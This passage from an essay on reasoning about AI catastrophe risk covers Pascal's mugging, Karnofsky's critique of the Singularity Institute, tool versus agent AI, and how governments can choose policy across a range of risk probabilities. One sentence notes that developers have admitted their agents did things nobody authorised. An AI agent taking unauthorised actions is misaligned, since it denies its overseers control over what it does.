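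This is the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than it looked. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses the same problem in charitable funding, where donors compare many rough estimates and choose the highest.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

The larger the harm, the lower the break-even probability. Someone who counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent may put the harm so high that nearly any probability above zero justifies nearly any sacrifice. Blaise Pascal argued similarly in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because any chance of eternal bliss, however small, outweighs any finite sacrifice. *AI Risk is Not a Pascal's Wager* gives a standard objection that several religions promise eternal bliss and the wager doesn't settle which one to join. A donor who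 funds an AI project for a one-in-a-billion chance that it saves humanity has a similar problem if the project is just as likely to cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

Yudkowsky described a more extreme case in 2007 and returned to it in 2013 in *Pascal's Muggle*. A stranger claims to run our world as a computer simulation and offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. One common way to assign starting probabilities is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits gets a probability of about one in a googol, which would be low enough to offset a promise of a googol lives. But a googolplex takes only a few more symbols to describe, so the number of promised lives grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Anyone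 who decides by multiplying the two would therefore have to pay the five dollars.

Hanson suggested avoiding this problem by setting the starting probability that someone can decide the fate of N others at roughly 1/N, since very few people can ever do so. Multiplying that probability by N lives cancels the N, so promising more lives doesn't strengthen the stranger's offer, and only the evidence for it matters.

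In Yudkowsky's story, the person who reasons this way refuses to pay, and the stranger responds by tearing a hole in the sky. The person still refuses, because no experience could be a googolplex times more likely if the offer is honest than if it isn't. The person later rejects a colleague's well-confirmed theory of physics because it implies that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants. Yudkowsky found this unsatisfactory, but he couldn't find a better rule than applying both the complexity penalty and the influence penalty.

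At the scale of the known universe, the second penalty doesn't prevent anyone from learning that they matter. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth. The starting probability of being in such a group is around 10⁻⁶⁸, which about 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome. By his estimate, the eyes send the brain a million bits a second. This is a reply to people who ask how anyone alive today could be so important, but it doesn't show that any particular project will have an effect.

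### Yudkowsky's denial

Yudkowsky has repeatedly denied that his argument depends on tiny odds. "I don't believe in multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts," he writes in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. He thinks people who plan their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff almost always fail, and that someone worried about extinction should look for a larger chance of preventing it.

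He had complained in 2009, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, that people infer small odds from large stakes. His example was cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. People hear that the payoff would be large, conclude the argument must work even for a tiny probability, and then assume the probability is tiny.

Yudkowsky also suspects that people choose a low probability because it excuses them from acting. In the 1930s, the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. The usual moral is that Fermi should have multiplied the low probability by the great harm. Yudkowsky thinks the ten per cent was itself a mistake, because nothing in known physics made a chain reaction unlikely.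 He guesses that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said one per cent or one in ten thousand. This is speculation, as Yudkowsky partly admits, but it is a good reason to write down a probability before discussing what it would oblige anyone to do.

The reader who defended him in 2010 calculated a one in 10,000 chance that his team would build the first friendly AI, which is the kind of chance he says people shouldn't chase. His answer to this objection would probably be that one should judge the whole effort. If work on friendly AI has a serious chance of saving the world, humanity should put a lot of work into it, and each contribution will have a small effect. Suppose a billion dollars of research would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. A $1,000 donation would then lower it by one in ten million on average, which is no stranger than paying for one brick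 of a dam. The donation would be a Pascalian wager only if the whole programme had a tiny chance of working.

The same reasoning applies to voting. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* cites estimates that the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. Suppose 20 million people vote, each vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, and the better government would be worth $500 to each of 40 million people. A vote for that government is then worth $2,000 to the country on average. However, electoral records help people estimate the chance of a close result, and donors to AI research have no comparable record.

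Some philosophers think it is a worse mistake to ignore tiny probabilities. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers a choice between saving one life and giving to speculative research that has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing vast numbers of blissful lives. He intuitively prefers to save the one life. But suppose that cutting the chance of success by a tenth is always an improvement if the number of lives rises a thousandfold. Then about 2,200 such steps lead from saving one life for certain to a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing vast numbers of lives. Anyone who still prefers to save the one life has to say which step made things worse, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement.

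### Karnofsky's two essays

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought AI was dangerous but still advised against funding the Singularity Institute. He wrote on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI's risks and benefits were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute wasn't a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

He made the general argument a year later, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to multiplying several guesses and acting on the product without allowing for how rough the result is. Suppose you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you compare only the estimates, you let the child drown. Donors who decide this way also give charities no reason to disclose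 evidence that might lower a favorable estimate.

Karnofsky's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, a starting view of how much good such actions usually do. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the formula for him. Suppose both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, and measure the value of an action in units of the prior's standard deviation, with the prior's average at 0. An estimate of X whose error has standard deviation s should then count as

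X / (1 + s²).

A claim of 10 with an error of 1 counts as 5. With an error of 10, it counts as about 0.1. If the error is always as large as the claim, a claim of X counts as X / (X² + 1), so a claim of 100 counts as only 0.01. Past a certain point, a larger promise from the stranger is therefore a weaker reason to pay.

That last result depends on assuming bell curves, which make extreme values almost impossible, but some actions really are thousands of times more valuable than others. Karnofsky mentions that one could apply the formula to logarithms instead. If the estimate is then uncertain by a fixed factor, and the prior is equally spread out, the adjusted value is roughly the square root of the claim. A claim of 100 counts as about 10 and a claim of a million as about 1,000, so larger claims still count for more. Karnofsky said he trusted his intuitive objections more than his formal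 framework. His argument that a rough estimate should count for less than a solid one of the same size holds whether the formula is applied to values or to their logarithms.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) applied his doubts to the institute directly. He put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI at over 90%, even if the institute had built a very powerful AI and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its friendliness. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory. If he was right, q_s for the institute was above 0.9, and its winning would have lowered the risk only if the other projects were even more likely to cause such an outcome.

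Karnofsky thought that what he called tool AI would be safer. Google Maps, for example, calculates a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky argued that AGI could work like Google Maps, and that the institute increased the danger by encouraging people to build agents. Yudkowsky replied that making a tool safe isn't much easier, because the hard part in both cases is getting the mathematics right. Other readers expected people to turn tools into agents for convenience. The agents that AI companies now sell suggest that these readers were right about the incentives.

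Karnofsky also gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove confused or unimportant. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the distinction matters and, if it does, a 10% chance that the institute's AI turns out well. Multiplying these gives 1%. If the institute also has a 1% chance of winning the race, the result falls to one in 10,000.

Supporters told Karnofsky that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, and noted that the most prominent people at the institute rejected the argument too. Karnofsky (2016) recalls that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on this argument. So Yudkowsky's denial may describe his own reasoning accurately but not explain well why people gave money.

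Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money in a fund reserved for such risks and wait for better organisations. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or ones it had not yet answered clearly in writing. The two men could discuss this without changing their probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because a high risk doesn't show that a particular charity can reduce it.

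### Reasons a government can give in public

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of AI risk, though they allow that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. People can ignore published odds on a horse race, so whoever publishes them owes no explanation, but people can't ignore a law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a probability with no method behind it is such a belief.

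Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would immediately disadvantage the people and companies who benefit from these models, to prevent a disaster that they may have good reason to doubt. A minister who told them that the experts' median was 3% would give them nothing they could examine, even if the 3% happened to be right.

Leaving companies alone may not avoid the problem. A company that builds a dangerous AI exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and a government that permits it is relying on a belief that the risk is acceptable. Reasonable people can reject that belief too. Governments also don't always put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

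A government can also have reasons to act that don't depend on a probability of extinction. It might require tests because developers have admitted that their agents did things nobody authorised. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that they would support making the safe arrival of AGI a global priority if they believed a forecast of 96% for AGI before 2040, in a sense of AGI that mattered. That would be a major policy based on a forecast of what AI can do rather than on a probability of extinction.

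They also worry that cost-benefit analysis leads to extreme measures. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and almost any restriction seems minor by comparison. But the benefit of a restriction depends on how much of the risk it would remove. A halt that only one country observed might remove very little, or increase the risk by leaving the race to less careful projects.

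Probabilities can inform policy on AI risk even if, as Christiano found, it is hard to define a world without efforts to make AI safe. One reader of the essay concluded from this difficulty that probabilities are useless for such policy, but a government can compare two specified policies without knowing what would happen if nobody did anything. The entry condition likewise requires only the risk with the cautious group in the race and the risk without it.

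Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A system for reporting AI failures might qualify if it exposed enough fraud and faulty software to justify its cost. Costlier policies qualify only over some range of risk estimates, and someone has to specify that range.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

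In this invented example, a government can only narrow the probability of an AI catastrophe to between 1% and 20%, and the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. The last two columns show each policy's cost plus the expected harm that remains.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk that remains | Total at 1% | Total at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | All | 1 | 20 |
| Strict testing | 3 | Half | 3.5 | 13 |
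| Halt | 9 | A tenth | 9.1 | 11 |

Strict testing is better than no new rules if the probability is above 6%, and the halt is better than strict testing if it is above 15%. An official could correctly say that testing is better than no new rules across a range of 6% to 20%, but not across a range of 1% to 20%.

A government that looks only at the worst case compares the totals at 20% and chooses the halt. This protects it if the pessimists are right, but makes its choice depend entirely on the top of the range. If the range ended at 14%, the worst cases would be 14, 10 and 10.4, and the government would choose testing. One alarmed adviser could change the policy by persuading the government to include a higher number.

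The government could instead try to limit its regret, the difference between the total for the policy it chose and the total for the best policy, given the true probability. The largest regret for no new rules is 9, which occurs at 20%, where the halt would have been best. The largest regret is 8.1 for the halt, at 1%, and only 2.5 for testing, so the government chooses testing. However, this choice can depend on policies that nobody adopts. Suppose the options also include a subsidy for AI companies that brings in 8 units and raises the risk by 80%. The subsidy is the best policy at 1%, so the largest regret for testing rises to 9.7. The government rejects the subsidy, which has a regret of 17 at 20%, but it now chooses no new rules over testing, because the largest regret for no new rules is still 9.

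With a weighted average, the government weights each probability by how plausible it finds it and uses the mean. If it gives the 1% estimate a weight of 80% and the 20% estimate a weight of 20%, the mean is 4.8%. The totals are then 4.8 for no new rules, 5.4 for testing and about 9.5 for the halt, so it chooses no new rules. With equal weights the mean is 10.5%, and it chooses testing. Of the three rules, the average best fits the betting account of probability, and it avoids the trap in which someone with a range turns down a certain gain. Its weakness is that the weights are as hard to defend in public as a single probability. But the government doesn't need exact weights to choose between testing and no new rules. It only has to judge whether the 20% estimate deserves a weight of more than about 26%.

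The average also treats a shaky probability the same as a solid one. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* considers this a mistake and says people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. A donor can hesitate by keeping the money, but for a government, hesitating could mean delaying either a restriction on AI or the AI itself. If good evidence is likely to arrive before the danger, a shaky estimate favours measures that the government can later reverse, such as a testing requirement that expires after two years unless the legislature renews it. If the evidence is likely to come too late, waiting for it has the same effect as choosing no new rules.
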